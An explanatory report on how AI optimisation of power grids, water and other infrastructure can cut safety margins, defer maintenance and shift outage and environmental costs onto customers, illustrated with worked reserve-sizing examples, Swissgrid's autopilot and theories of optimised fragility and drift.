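# Safety, maintenance, resilience and environmental costs shifted by AI-optimised infrastructure

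## What does AI optimise in infrastructure, and which costs can it leave out?

Operators of power grids, railways, roads and water systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, schedule and control equipment, and find parts that are close to failing. They do this largely to save money. Infrastructure has a lot of spare capacity, such as power stations that idle in case another one trips, second pumps, and inspectors who walk track that is nearly always sound. Operators can use accurate predictions to identify spare capacity that is unnecessary, but they can also use the same software to cut capacity that people still need. They save just as much either way, but in the second case other people bear the costs later, for example when a shop loses power or the next owner has to pay for repairs.

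Software that lowers the operator's costs exactly as instructed can still shift costs onto other people if the instructions leave those people's costs out.

US law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that works towards human-defined objectives and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of American electricity companies for the US Department of Energy, uses that definition as its starting point. (T&D is transmission and distribution, the long-distance and local parts of a grid.) Most of the software in question is not a chatbot, and the techniques the study describes range from decision trees to neural networks.

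### Terms

The example of a town's water supply is enough to define the terms. Pumps fill a tank on a hill, the tank feeds the houses, and electricity costs less at night than by day.

- An *optimiser* is software that chooses the actions scoring best on a stated goal, whether by machine learning, mathematical programming or both: here, the program that decides each hour which pumps run.
- The *objective* is the quantity that the optimiser has to minimise or maximise, such as the pumping station's electricity bill.
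- A *constraint* is a limit that the optimiser must respect whatever it does to the objective, such as a rule that the tank never drops below two metres.
- The *safety margin* is the distance between normal operation and the point where equipment or service fails, so if the upper streets lose pressure at one metre, the two-metre rule leaves a margin of one metre.
- *Redundancy* means spare components, routes or staff that can take over when something fails, such as a second pump that usually stands idle.
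- *Resilience* is the ability to limit the loss of service in a disruption and to recover from it, and a town that loses water for two hours after a burst main has more of it than a town that goes dry for two days.
- *Deferred maintenance* is work that an asset needs and its owner has put off, such as a worn pump bearing left in place for another year.
- An *externality*, or shifted cost, is a cost of an operator's decision that falls on others and that the operator does not pay, such as the lost trade of a laundry on the upper street when the tank runs dry.

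The electricity bill covers running the pumps but not what a laundry loses when the tank runs dry. An operator could include that loss in what the AI optimises, but would first have to estimate it, and operators are often unsure of their own figures for major disruptions. In 2026 the research firm Zpryme surveyed 141 people in the North American utility industry on behalf of S&C Electric, an equipment maker. T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'* reports that only 48% of the utilities agreed that their reliability measures accurately reflect how they perform in such disruptions. An optimiser using such measures might score a sturdy network and a fragile one about the same.

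### Four uses, by how much the software may do

Forecasting software produces a number but cannot act on it. Electricity companies have forecast demand for decades. According to Stewart and colleagues, machine learning now often outperforms the older statistical models. Utilities can use similar methods to predict wind and solar output, storm outages, and which transformers are likely to overload in a heat wave.

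Estimates of how many companies use AI to forecast demand vary widely. S&P Global (2026) surveyed staff at utilities and oil and gas firms and found that 74% of utilities used it. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) survey, apparently from 2024, in which only 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as load forecasting. Growth between the two surveys may explain part of the gap, but differences in what they asked probably explain more. S&P Global's figure seems to cover any use of AI for forecasting, while the IEA asked about daily operations. The IEA also surveyed grid operators, while S&P Global's figure covers utilities of all kinds.

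When AI is used for advice, it proposes an action or an assessment and a person decides. California's grid operator, CAISO, is piloting an assistant to help with the outage reports that its staff otherwise sift by hand, often under time pressure. CSIS reports that grid operators were sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software in an advisory role. S&P Global's respondents scoped about a quarter of the AI projects they had funded in the past year as fully autonomous, and another 25% as autonomous under preset conditions. In the remaining half, roughly, a person presumably still approves what happens.

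Automatic control removes people from individual decisions, and the figures for its use need careful interpretation. S&P Global's figure of a quarter is a target companies set for their projects, including oil and gas projects, not a count of working systems. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026. T&D World's *Deloitte*, a summary of the results, puts the share piloting or deploying agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, at 38%. Some of those agents may only handle paperwork and not control any equipment.

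Stewart and colleagues write that the industry still approaches fully autonomous grid optimisation with caution, but they describe working cases. Entergy Louisiana, a utility, uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are near failure, and its system reroutes power and isolates faults automatically. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages, though that count depends on an estimate of how many would have happened without it. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, also has an automated optimiser. Older automation gives some sense of the pace of adoption. Only 12% of utilities in Zpryme's survey had fully deployed self-healing switchgear, which locates a fault, isolates it and restores supply around it without needing AI.

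AI is most established in inspection and maintenance planning. S&P Global found that 75% of utilities used predictive maintenance, and 70% of the grid operators in the IEA survey used AI to manage and plan their assets. Deloitte's respondents named asset inspection, condition monitoring and early fault detection among their most mature applications. Programs that rank transformers or flag photographs can create risk even though they don't operate breakers, because their output determines where crews go. A defect they miss can sit for months before anyone is assigned to inspect it.

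None of these surveys polled railways or road authorities. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, describes AI as widely deployed for fault detection and predictive maintenance across critical infrastructure, including transport and water. This supports the same general picture but gives no percentage. In American rail, the dispute is over the track inspection waiver, which concerns how far automated measurement may replace human inspectors.

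Even for electricity, the adoption figures reflect intentions as much as results. S&P Global's respondents said 37% of the AI initiatives they had begun in the past year were operational and delivering value, while 34% had been terminated. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the IEA says AI in the energy sector will probably stay confined to small pilots unless data, skills and policy improve.

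Outsiders can't easily check any of this. In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI, complaining that the extent of that use is not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). A month earlier, New York's regulator had voted to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The companies may not know much more themselves. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

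### The case for trimming

People who want more AI in control rooms mostly think today's safety margins are too crude, and don't see themselves as trading safety for money. Dalrymple (2025), who directs a programme on AI with safety guarantees at ARIA, a British government research agency, argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that grid operators err on the side of caution because they lack a detailed view of how close they are to a blackout. They run backup plants at part load, and often keep coal or gas units going while renewable energy goes to waste. He puts Britain's total spending on balancing supply and demand at over £3 billion a year, though better forecasts would save only some of that.

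A power line can safely carry less on a hot, still day than on a cold, windy one, but operators have traditionally given it one fixed, conservative rating for both. CSIS puts the cost of congestion on US lines at over $20 billion a year, because operators must run expensive local generators when cheap power can't get through. Weather-based ratings let operators raise the limit when conditions permit and lower it when conditions are bad. A fixed rating is too high on days when the weather is worse than it allows for, so replacing it with ratings based on good forecasts can increase both capacity and safety.

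The environmental argument for trimming the margin is also fair. Where the margin consists of gas plants burning fuel in case they are needed, trimming it would reduce the pollution they impose on other people.

The total benefit is less certain. IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of extra transmission capacity in existing lines and save up to $110 billion a year in power plants by 2035. These figures come from a scenario in which energy companies overcome many of the present barriers to AI, not from a forecast. The IEA also acknowledges that improvements in reliability and resilience are hard to quantify beyond individual case studies.

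Dalrymple wants a mathematical proof that a neural network connected to the grid would keep voltage, backup power and similar quantities within set bounds. When he wrote in June 2025, his teams were still developing the languages for stating such proofs.

### Who pays when a cost moves

An operator can shift costs by cutting safety margins, postponing maintenance, reducing redundancy, or burdening the environment. AI did not cause the losses cited below, but they show who bears the cost when infrastructure fails for any reason.

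Thinner safety margins save the operator money but expose customers to larger losses. A grid with less *reserve* (generating or storage capacity kept ready to cover forecast errors and failures) works normally on most days, so the operator saves a little each day, but customers lose a lot on the few days when the reserve is too small. Deloitte estimated that outages cost US customers $121 billion in 2024, nearly double the seven-year average. Extreme weather contributed to the rise. On a railway, passengers bear the equivalent loss, which can include injury.

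Postponing maintenance shifts costs to later owners and ratepayers, and to people near the asset when it fails. Predicting failures can lead a utility to replace equipment earlier or later. Entergy's system leads the company to replace transformers before they fail, but another utility could use the same predictions to keep every transformer running until shortly before it is expected to fail.

Removing redundancy hurts everyone who relied on it without knowing it was there. A fire at one electrical substation closed Heathrow airport for a day in early 2025. Dalrymple counts over 1,300 cancelled flights and tens of millions in economic damage, most of it presumably borne by parties other than the substation's operator. Staff who can run a system manually are also a form of redundancy. Stewart and colleagues worry that reliance on AI could condition staff not to understand the grid that the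 AI depends on. The control room would then have lost its manual backup even if it kept every operator.

Environmental burdens fall on neighbours, on people downstream or downwind, and on the river or the air. Some come from the computing. Coldicutt and colleagues give the example of data centres that raise productivity in a workplace while contributing to a shortage of drinking water in the surrounding community. Their wider point, which applies to all four routes, is that those who gain from AI may not be those it harms, and that traditional safety frameworks do not cover how to decide whose outcome counts for more.

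### A real saving and a shifted cost

Each of these cuts can also be good engineering, which makes them hard to judge from outside. Removing spare capacity is a real saving when better information has made it unnecessary, but it shifts a cost when the operator removes it because other people bear the loss.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a grid operator holds 1,000 megawatts of reserve. New forecasts cut its errors by a fifth, on the worst days as well as the ordinary ones, so 800 megawatts now cover what 1,000 used to cover. The operator drops to 800 and saves £10 million a year. This is a real saving, because its customers lose power no more often than before. A second operator, whose forecasts have not improved, makes the same cut and saves the same amount, but the extra outages cost its customers £14 million a year. Its accounts look identical to the first operator's because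 they leave out the customers' losses.

Suppose the second operator's customers lose only £6 million. Society is then £4 million better off, so the cut may be worth making, but the £6 million is still a cost shifted to customers. Lower bills might return some of the money, but not necessarily to the customers who lost it. A household might save a few pounds a year while a shop loses a day's trade.

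Real cases are likely to combine savings with shifted costs. If forecast errors shrink by a tenth and the operator cuts its reserve by a fifth, only about half of the cut is a saving, and the rest leaves customers with more risk. The problem is worse if forecasts improve on ordinary days but not in storms, because the lower average error seems to justify cutting the reserve that protected customers in storms.

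Deferring an upgrade to wires or pipes doesn't always save money. CSIS lists deferred upgrades among the ways AI can reduce expenses for ratepayers. Ratepayers do avoid the price of a new power line if a weather-aware rating shows that the existing line has spare capacity. But if that line is wearing out, they only delay the expense, and the next owner will have to replace it in a hurry at a higher price.

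## Why would an optimiser cut a safety margin that society wants?

Customers bear most of the loss when a safety margin proves too thin, so the operator's cheapest plan, which optimisers are good at finding, leaves less margin than society wants. A worked example shows how large this gap can be, and when better forecasting helps or harms customers.

### Why the cheapest plan sits at a limit

In the town with the water tank, the water level under the cheapest plan falls all day and reaches exactly the two-metre minimum as the cheaper night rate begins. If the tank still held 2.3 metres at that moment, the town would have paid the day rate to pump 30 centimetres of water that it could have pumped more cheaply an hour later. The same reasoning applies to most problems of this kind. If moving slightly closer to a limit would lower the cost, a plan that stops short of the limit can't be the cheapest.

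An engineer running the pumps by hand may have kept the town's water tank at three metres out of habit, although the rules required only two. When software takes over, the extra metre disappears because it isn't in the rules, even though nobody decided that the town could do without it.

The optimal plan can stay within every limit with room to spare if the objective includes a cost that grows as the margin shrinks. If the operator had to compensate customers on the upper streets for low pressure, the cheapest plan might keep the tank at 2.5 metres. So a margin survives optimisation if a constraint protects it or the objective includes the cost of losing it.

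The *shadow price* of a constraint is the saving from relaxing it slightly, per unit of relaxation. If letting the tank fall to 1.9 metres would save £2 a day, the two-metre rule has a shadow price of £20 per metre per day. A rule that doesn't limit the plan has a shadow price of zero. Standard software for linear problems (where costs and limits are all straight-line functions) calculates shadow prices along with the plan, so a manager can list the safety rules that cost the most. But shadow prices include only what the objective includes. The £20 is the operator's gain from a looser rule and excludes any cost to the laundry on the upper street, so the manager can't tell from it whether the rule is too strict.

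### How much reserve would an operator buy?

Suppose a grid operator buys reserve each hour at $10 per megawatt (MW); the numbers are again invented. The forecast error, actual demand minus forecast demand, is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 MW. If the error exceeds the reserve, R, some customers lose power for that hour, so a shortage of 50 MW leaves 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) unserved.

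Each MWh of electricity not supplied costs customers an estimated $10,000, a figure called the *value of lost load*. The operator must pay them $1,000 per MWh in compensation, which reduces their loss to $9,000. The cost to society is still $10,000, because compensation only transfers money from the operator to customers.

One more megawatt of reserve costs $10 for certain. It helps only if the error exceeds the reserve that the operator already has, and then it saves one MWh. Its expected benefit is therefore the cost of an unserved MWh multiplied by the chance of such an hour. The operator should keep buying until the last megawatt only just pays for itself, which happens when

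P(error > R) = reserve cost / outage cost.

Calculus gives the same rule. If each unit of reserve costs c and each unit of outage costs v, the expected total cost of holding reserve R is cR + v × E[max(error − R, 0)]. Its slope with respect to R is c − v × P(error > R), which is zero at the minimum.

For the operator, the ratio is 10/1,000, or 1%. A normal variable lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so the operator buys 233 MW. For society, the ratio is 10/10,000, or 0.1%, which corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, or 309 MW. The operator has no financial reason to buy the extra 76 MW.

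*Expected unserved energy* is the average amount of electricity demand that goes unmet in a period. For a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, it equals σ × [φ(z) − z × P(Z > z)], where z is the reserve R divided by σ, Z is a normal variable with a standard deviation of one, and φ is the height of its bell curve. Expected unserved energy is about 0.34 MWh per hour with 233 MW of reserve and 0.03 MWh with 309 MW. The smaller reserve saves the operator roughly $450 an hour, after compensation, but its customers lose an extra $2,800.

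Suppose a regulator requires 309 MW of reserve. Dropping one megawatt would save the operator $10 an hour on reserve and add $1 to the compensation it expects to pay (0.1% of $1,000). The rule's shadow price is therefore $9 per MW per hour, even though dropping that megawatt would cost society as much as it saved, $10. To the operator, the rule would seem expensive and almost useless.

### What happens when AI improves the forecast?

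Now an AI forecast cuts the standard deviation to 60 MW. The prices haven't changed, so the operator still accepts a 1% chance of a shortage, which takes 140 MW of reserve. Expected unserved energy falls to 0.20 MWh per hour. Customers are better off even with 40% less reserve, because shortages are as frequent as before but 40% smaller on average.

Hollnagel (2018) cites a "law of stretched systems", credited to Lawrence Hirschhorn, which holds that people use any improvement in a system to work it harder. The operator here does roughly that. It could have kept 233 MW of reserve and almost eliminated shortages, but it used the better forecast to buy less.

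If the forecast improves only in ordinary conditions, the standard deviation of its error is still 100 MW under stress, such as in a storm unlike any in the training data. With 140 MW of reserve, expected unserved energy then rises to 3.7 MWh per hour, about eleven times its level before the AI was introduced.

| Case | Reserve | Chance of a shortage in an hour | Unserved energy per hour | Loss left with customers per hour |
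|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast, operator's choice | 233 MW | 1% | 0.34 MWh | $3,050 |
| Old forecast, best for society | 309 MW | 0.1% | 0.03 MWh | $250 |
| AI forecast, operator's choice | 140 MW | 1% | 0.20 MWh | $1,830 |
| AI forecast, but the error is still 100 MW | 140 MW | 8% | 3.7 MWh | $33,300 |

If the old forecast was equally good in all weather, customers lose out overall once such stressful hours make up more than about 4% of the year, or two weeks. The operator pays only a tenth of the damage, so it still gains until they make up about 30%. Between 4% and 30%, the operator's accounts show a successful AI project while its customers are worse off than before.

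The usual measure of accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. The forecast error has a standard deviation of 100 MW in 4% of hours and 60 MW in the rest, which gives 62 MW over the whole year. An operator checking its new forecast against a year of data could easily conclude that it was as good as promised.

### What would fat tails change?

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Errors with *fat tails* are usually small, but large ones are more common than in a normal distribution. A forecast that is good on most days and poor in storms produces fat-tailed errors.

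Suppose the old forecast's errors followed a fat-tailed curve with the same standard deviation of 100 MW (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a standard choice). If the operator assumed a bell curve and bought 233 MW, shortages would occur in 1.4% of hours instead of the 1% it expected. Counting how often customers lose power would miss most of the damage, because some of the shortages would be huge. Expected unserved energy would be about 1.8 MWh per hour, five times the planned figure.

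Even if the operator knew the true curve, it would buy only 262 MW, while the best amount for society would be 590 MW. The gap grows from 76 to 328 MW because society cares more about the one-in-a-thousand hour than the operator does, and fat tails make that hour much worse.

### Highly optimised tolerance

The reserve example has only one quantity to adjust. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses a toy model of a forest to study what happens when a designer optimises a whole layout.

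The model forest is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either bare or holding a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if it holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after the spark. In a randomly planted forest, the yield rises with density until the trees join into one large cluster, and then falls because a single spark can burn most of them.

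Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, each on the square that most increased the expected yield, given how likely sparks were to land in each place. This produced yields above 0.9. The trees formed compact blocks separated by firebreaks. Most of the firebreaks were where sparks were common, and the blocks were large where sparks were rare.

This forest copes very well with the sparks it was planned for but badly with others. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, they often hit the big blocks, and large fires become more likely than small ones. A single tree in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next block. A randomly planted forest has bigger fires on average, but small changes to it make little difference. Carlson and Doyle call the optimised state *highly optimised tolerance*, or HOT. The operator with 140 MW of reserve is in a similar position, because its margin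 covers the errors it expects but is much too small for others.

They think power grids share this pattern, because grids withstand most disturbances but occasionally suffer multibillion-dollar failures that begin with something minor. However, they base this on the resemblance and did not test it, and they write that the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

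*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) makes the most useful objection, pointing out that maximising average yield treats the loss of a whole forest as only ten times as bad as the loss of a tenth of it. Such a design has disastrous fires fairly often, even if every firebreak is perfect and the sparks land as expected. The paper then changes the objective so that larger losses count more than proportionally. On a 128 by 128 grid, this reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, and eliminated fires that burned everything.

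If that result carries over to infrastructure, operators could keep most of the savings from optimisation and avoid the worst failures. It may not carry over, because Newman and colleagues note that risk aversion could cost more in other models. They also only conjecture that their design would cope better with unexpected sparks, though the reason they give is sensible: its largest blocks are smaller, so less can burn when something goes wrong. (Engineers have formal versions of this idea, such as robust optimisation, which plans for a whole range of conditions.)

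Other critics question HOT as an explanation of disaster statistics. In both the model and many real systems, failure sizes follow a *power law*, meaning that large events become rarer only slowly as size increases. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that, in a generalised version of the model, Carlson and Doyle derived their power law of failures from other power laws they had assumed. Newman and colleagues found that the slope of the forest model's power law doesn't match that of real forest fires, which are large even more often than the model implies. A rival theory, self-organised criticality, holds that a system's internal dynamics bring it to a critical state without any designer. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) argues that the two theories differ mainly in how they explain large, possibly catastrophic events. A power law in blackout records therefore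 can't show that optimisation caused the blackouts.

The point about fragility mostly holds despite these criticisms. A designer who has a limited number of firebreaks and puts nearly all of them where sparks usually land will have few left for anywhere else, whatever the statistics of fire sizes turn out to be.

### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Carlson and Doyle's forester can see the whole grid, but *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) argues that organisations move towards the limit of safe operation even when nobody in them can see everything.

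Rasmussen pictures an organisation's way of working as a point inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can handle, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push the point away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures push it towards the safety boundary. People constantly vary how they work in small ways, which he compares to the random movement of gas molecules, and the two pressures turn these variations into a steady drift.

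Backup protections can make the drift hard to notice. If a plant has several independent defences, weakening one has no visible effect, because the others still work. People in another department may be weakening those at the same time.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. In a diagram, he traces the accident to decisions about ship design, harbours, cargo, passengers, schedules and crew work. For example, excess loads made the ship less stable, and time pressure affected how crews worked. Each group tried to be cost-effective in its own area, and none fully saw how its decisions combined with the others'.

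Rasmussen warns that adding more margin may not help for long, because people adapt to it. Safety can even get worse if the redesigned system leaves less room to recover once people start to lose control.

The shadow price measures one form of the cost pressure Rasmussen described. If a manager sees every month that a safety rule costs $9 per MW per hour and no shortages have occurred, asking for a slightly looser rule will seem reasonable. The optimiser moves to the new limit as soon as someone changes the setting. After another quiet year, the manager may ask again. An organisation can therefore drift towards unsafe operation even if its software obeys every constraint, because people still set the constraints.

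### Is the drift real?

Rasmussen's theory is hard to test because its well-known diagram has no specified variables, units or measurable boundaries, as Krasnovsky (2026) notes in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*. The paper tries to supply them for software that retries failed requests, where each retry may rescue a request but also adds work. In two test runs, retries made up 16.67% of attempts, well under a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other, so a check of the current level would have missed the difference.

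This is a start, but the limits in Krasnovsky's tests are administrative, and he hasn't yet linked them to failures. He also doesn't measure the organisational pressures that are supposed to cause the drift.

The evidence for drift is also weaker than the vivid cases suggest. Rasmussen relies on court reports from accidents including Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Almost any company is under pressure to cut costs, so investigators who look for that pressure before an accident will usually find it. Reiman and Rollenhagen discuss this problem using Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". A fair test would compare companies that had accidents with similar companies that faced the same pressure but had no accidents.

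*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) argues that safety theorists seldom turn their ideas into testable models, and that accidents are too rare and too open to interpretation to settle arguments between theories. The paper doesn't single out Rasmussen, but his model is hard to test too. It allows for safety campaigns that push back against the drift, so a company that stays safe for decades fits the model as well as one that has a disaster.

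Drift is hard to test by experiment. As *Sociotechnical approaches to workplace safety* points out, researchers couldn't ethically cut an oil refinery's staff gradually while raising its production targets to see when it became unsafe. The idea of drift is probably best treated as a plausible warning about what to monitor. It doesn't establish that a given operator is moving towards an accident, or how quickly.

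### When do correct prices or better forecasts solve the problem?

In the reserve example, correct prices remove the conflict between the operator and its customers. If the operator had to pay $10,000 for each unserved MWh, it would buy 309 MW with the old forecast and 185 MW with the new one, the amounts society wants.

This depends on getting the price right. The value of lost load differs greatly between a hospital and a household with a full freezer, so one average figure leaves some customers undercompensated. The operator must also be able to pay. A blackout can cause losses larger than the company's assets, and past that point its owners have no more to lose from a bigger one. (Regulators can also put a price on reserve itself, which doesn't require them to collect the money after a disaster.)

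Correct prices don't fix a bad forecast. If the operator paid the full cost and bought 185 MW, but the forecast error under stress was still 100 MW, expected unserved energy would be about 1.2 MWh per hour. That is a third of the 3.7 MWh with the wrong price, but 75 times what the operator had planned for. The operator would at least pay for its own mistake, and would have a much stronger reason to test the forecast in bad weather.

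Better forecasts reduce the shifted cost without eliminating it. When the standard deviation of the forecast error falls from 100 to 60 MW in all conditions, the gap between what the operator buys and what society wants shrinks from 76 to 46 MW. It would reach zero only with a perfect forecast. Customers can be confident of gaining only if the improvement holds in the rare hours that cause most of the losses, which are also the hours with the least data.

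### What does AI add to ordinary cost-cutting?

Companies can cut safety margins too far without AI. Rasmussen's examples all predate modern machine learning, and a manager with a spreadsheet could make the same mistake with the reserve.

AI makes it easier to cut margins often and in detail. A person might review the reserve once a year, with a meeting and a written justification. An optimiser can reset it every hour, using forecasts that few people in the company fully understand. It can also find savings in thousands of places that nobody had time to examine. Some of those savings will come from cutting unwritten margins, such as keeping a tank a metre fuller than required.

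Searching through so many options also makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a thousand possible schedules, too high for some and too low for others. Schedules whose risk it has underestimated will be overrepresented among those that look both cheap and safe, and the optimiser selects from that group. A manager who cuts every department's budget by 10% may do a lot of damage, but doesn't systematically favour cuts whose risk has been underestimated.

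On the other hand, an optimiser needs explicit limits, and it keeps to them on a busy night when a tired person might not. Outsiders who can see its objective and constraints can check whether they include customers' losses, which is harder with a manager's habits. Similar software could show staff how close the system is to failure. Rasmussen thought the most promising way to reduce risk was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than requiring a large margin that wears away unpredictably under pressure.

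## Does AI make power grids run closer to their limits?

AI does make power grids run closer to their limits in a literal sense, because operators buy much of this software to carry more power on the same wires. This can still be safe if the operator knows more precisely where the limit is. For customers, it matters which margin shrinks and whether the information that replaces it stays accurate when equipment fails. The evidence comes from utility pilots, company claims, simulations and one automated system in live use in Switzerland, and the most worrying result comes from a model that predates modern AI.

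### The N-1 rule

The *N-1 rule* requires a grid to keep working after losing any single major component, such as a line, transformer or power station. (N is the number of components.) Suppose two identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 1,000 MW. If they carried 1,800 MW between them and one failed, all 1,800 MW would immediately shift to the other and overload it. The operator therefore limits the pair to 1,000 MW, so each line carries no more than half of what it could. With three such lines, the limit would be 2,000 MW.

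The empty half is needed only when something fails, so an optimiser not constrained by the N-1 rule would fill it. The town's pumping program lets the tank fall to two metres for the same reason.

Real networks have many parallel routes, and power divides among them according to the lines' electrical properties, so operators use software to calculate the flows that would follow each possible failure. After a component fails, the grid still works but may not survive the next failure, so operators have to rearrange generation until it can. The rule doesn't protect against two unrelated failures in quick succession or one error that affects many components at once. Planners also test some double failures, such as the loss of two circuits that share a tower.

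Weather-based line ratings, forecast-based reserves and faster dispatch software change the figures operators use to apply the rule, but can all leave the rule itself in place.

### Weather-based line ratings

The limit on a power line is often a temperature. Current heats the metal, the metal expands, and the line sags towards the trees and roads below. At a steady temperature, the heat entering the line equals the heat leaving it:

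I²R + solar heating = wind cooling + radiated heat

Here I is the current and R is the line's resistance. The most current that the line can carry is therefore

I = √[(wind cooling + radiated heat − solar heating) / R],

with every term calculated at the highest temperature the line may safely reach. Because of the square root, doubling the net cooling raises capacity by 41%.

Engineers set a power line's fixed rating by assuming hot, still weather. *Dynamic line rating* instead uses measurements and forecasts of the weather along the route, which reduces the margin created by the difference between assumed and actual weather.

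The U.S. Department of Energy's *Smart Transmission Tools Modernize America's Power Grid* describes GLASS, an Idaho National Laboratory program for calculating dynamic line ratings, which Avangrid and the New York Power Authority have built into their operations. According to Energy Central's summary of the same title, such ratings let utilities move 10–40% more power over existing lines. The utility PPL avoided a $12 million rebuild and cut congestion costs by $64 million. Oncor raised capacity by up to 14%, and Duquesne Light by 25% in tests. These results measure capacity and money, not how often a rating turned out to be too high.

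The N-1 rule makes that kind of error hard to notice. Suppose a forecast of wind raises the rating of the city's two lines from 1,000 to 1,200 MW each. The operator then sends 1,200 MW across the pair, or 600 MW on each line. If the wind drops and the true limit falls back to 1,000 MW, nothing happens, because both lines are still far below it. The error matters only if one line fails during the lull and leaves the other carrying 1,200 MW. An operator could use overoptimistic ratings for years without visible harm, which is the problem Rasmussen described in plants with several defences.

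A line takes several minutes to heat up, so operators with live temperature readings may have time to reduce the flow. But the lull or a fault in the forecasting software affects both lines at once.

### Reserves sized by forecast

In the earlier reserve calculation, the operator bought reserve only to cover its forecast errors. Real operators must also cover the sudden loss of a large power station, which is the N-1 rule applied to generation.

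Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland* describes three layers of reserves. Primary reserves respond within seconds of a failure. An automatic signal from Swissgrid then activates secondary reserves, which replace the primary reserves within a few minutes and free them for the next emergency. If the problem lasts longer than 15 minutes, tertiary reserves can take over and free the secondary reserves in the same way.

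Since September 2025, Swissgrid has set the coming week's secondary and tertiary reserves separately for each four-hour block. The calculation uses past imbalances, past voluntary offers of extra reserve from power companies, the possible loss of the largest power station, and emergency contracts. Swissgrid can therefore hold less reserve at times of day that seldom need it. The new information is a record of when large imbalances have occurred, which doesn't require sophisticated AI.

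So far the effect is small. Most of the differences between the four-hour blocks are under 50 MW. Swissgrid bought slightly less secondary reserve in 2025 because of the new procedure, but in response it bought more tertiary reserve for increasing supply. Solar forecast errors aren't yet the main reason for holding reserve, because the loss of a conventional power station would be much larger.

This limits how far better forecasts can reduce reserves. If the operator in the earlier example had needed at least 200 MW to cover the loss of its largest power station, it could not have cut its reserve to 140 MW, however accurate its forecasts appeared.

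### Swissgrid's autopilot

Swissgrid also uses AI to decide when to use the reserves it has bought. Electricity supply and demand never match their schedules exactly, so the company corrects the difference by ordering *control energy* from power stations and other providers. It can order tertiary energy in advance in 15-minute blocks, or wait for the secondary reserve to respond automatically, usually at a higher price. A program called the Optimizer forecasts the imbalance up to two hours ahead and then chooses what to activate. In Loser's *Active Balancing Meeting* (2026), a set of slides by several Swissgrid staff, the project manager Katja Moehring describes its decision as how much tertiary energy to buy.

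Swissgrid's control-room tool at first only gave advice. According to Swissgrid, control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, so the company brought in interns to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, developers turned it into an autopilot that activates control energy by itself.

The autopilot is mainly meant to save money. It picks the cheapest offers, although Moehring says it also takes system stability and risk into account. Swissgrid doesn't have the same incentive as the operator in the reserve example, because it passes the cost of control energy on to the *balance groups*, the accounts through which producers, suppliers and traders settle their electricity. Consumers eventually pay this cost, so most of the saving should reach them too.

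Swissgrid's software has several safeguards. Swissgrid (2026) states that it activates control energy automatically only "up to a certain threshold", but does not give the figure. Operators watch the grid and regularly check the results. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* adds that the system uses manually activated reserve first and saves the automatic reserve for critical situations.

Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) compares its autopilot with human operators. The autopilot performed 96% of activations. The average imbalance forecast error fell from 81 to 51 MW, and projected annual costs fell from €256 million to €198 million. The system activated 26% more of the slower, cheaper energy and 28% less secondary energy.

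With the software, *counter-activations*, which are corrections in the opposite direction, also rose by about a tenth. If the software orders 200 MW in advance and the grid needs only 120 MW, other reserves have to cancel the extra 80 MW. Swissgrid calls this the "riskier, but economically optimal path".

The autopilot probably doesn't push the grid closer to its limits on an ordinary day, since using less of the automatic reserve for routine corrections leaves more of it to protect customers in a sudden emergency. A badly wrong forecast could have the opposite effect, because the secondary reserve would have to correct the software's mistake as well as any new fault.

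The savings are less certain than the presentation suggests. A saving of €58 million a year would come to about €39 million for the eight months from May to December 2025, but Swissgrid reported around €20 million for the year. *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future*, by the company's chairman and chief executive, Bult and Zumwald, refers to "tens of millions of francs". Swissgrid (2026) also reports that activations of secondary energy fell by 22% in the first ten months of 2025 from the same months of 2024, but credits the AI with only part of the fall. Balance groups had also improved their solar forecasts over that period. All these figures come from Swissgrid.

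Swissgrid reported 100% grid availability in 2025, so there is no sign that the savings interrupted customers' supply. But eight months of using the autopilot is too short to detect a rare risk. Even if the autopilot caused a blackout once every 20 years on average, there would be a 97% chance of no blackout in eight months.

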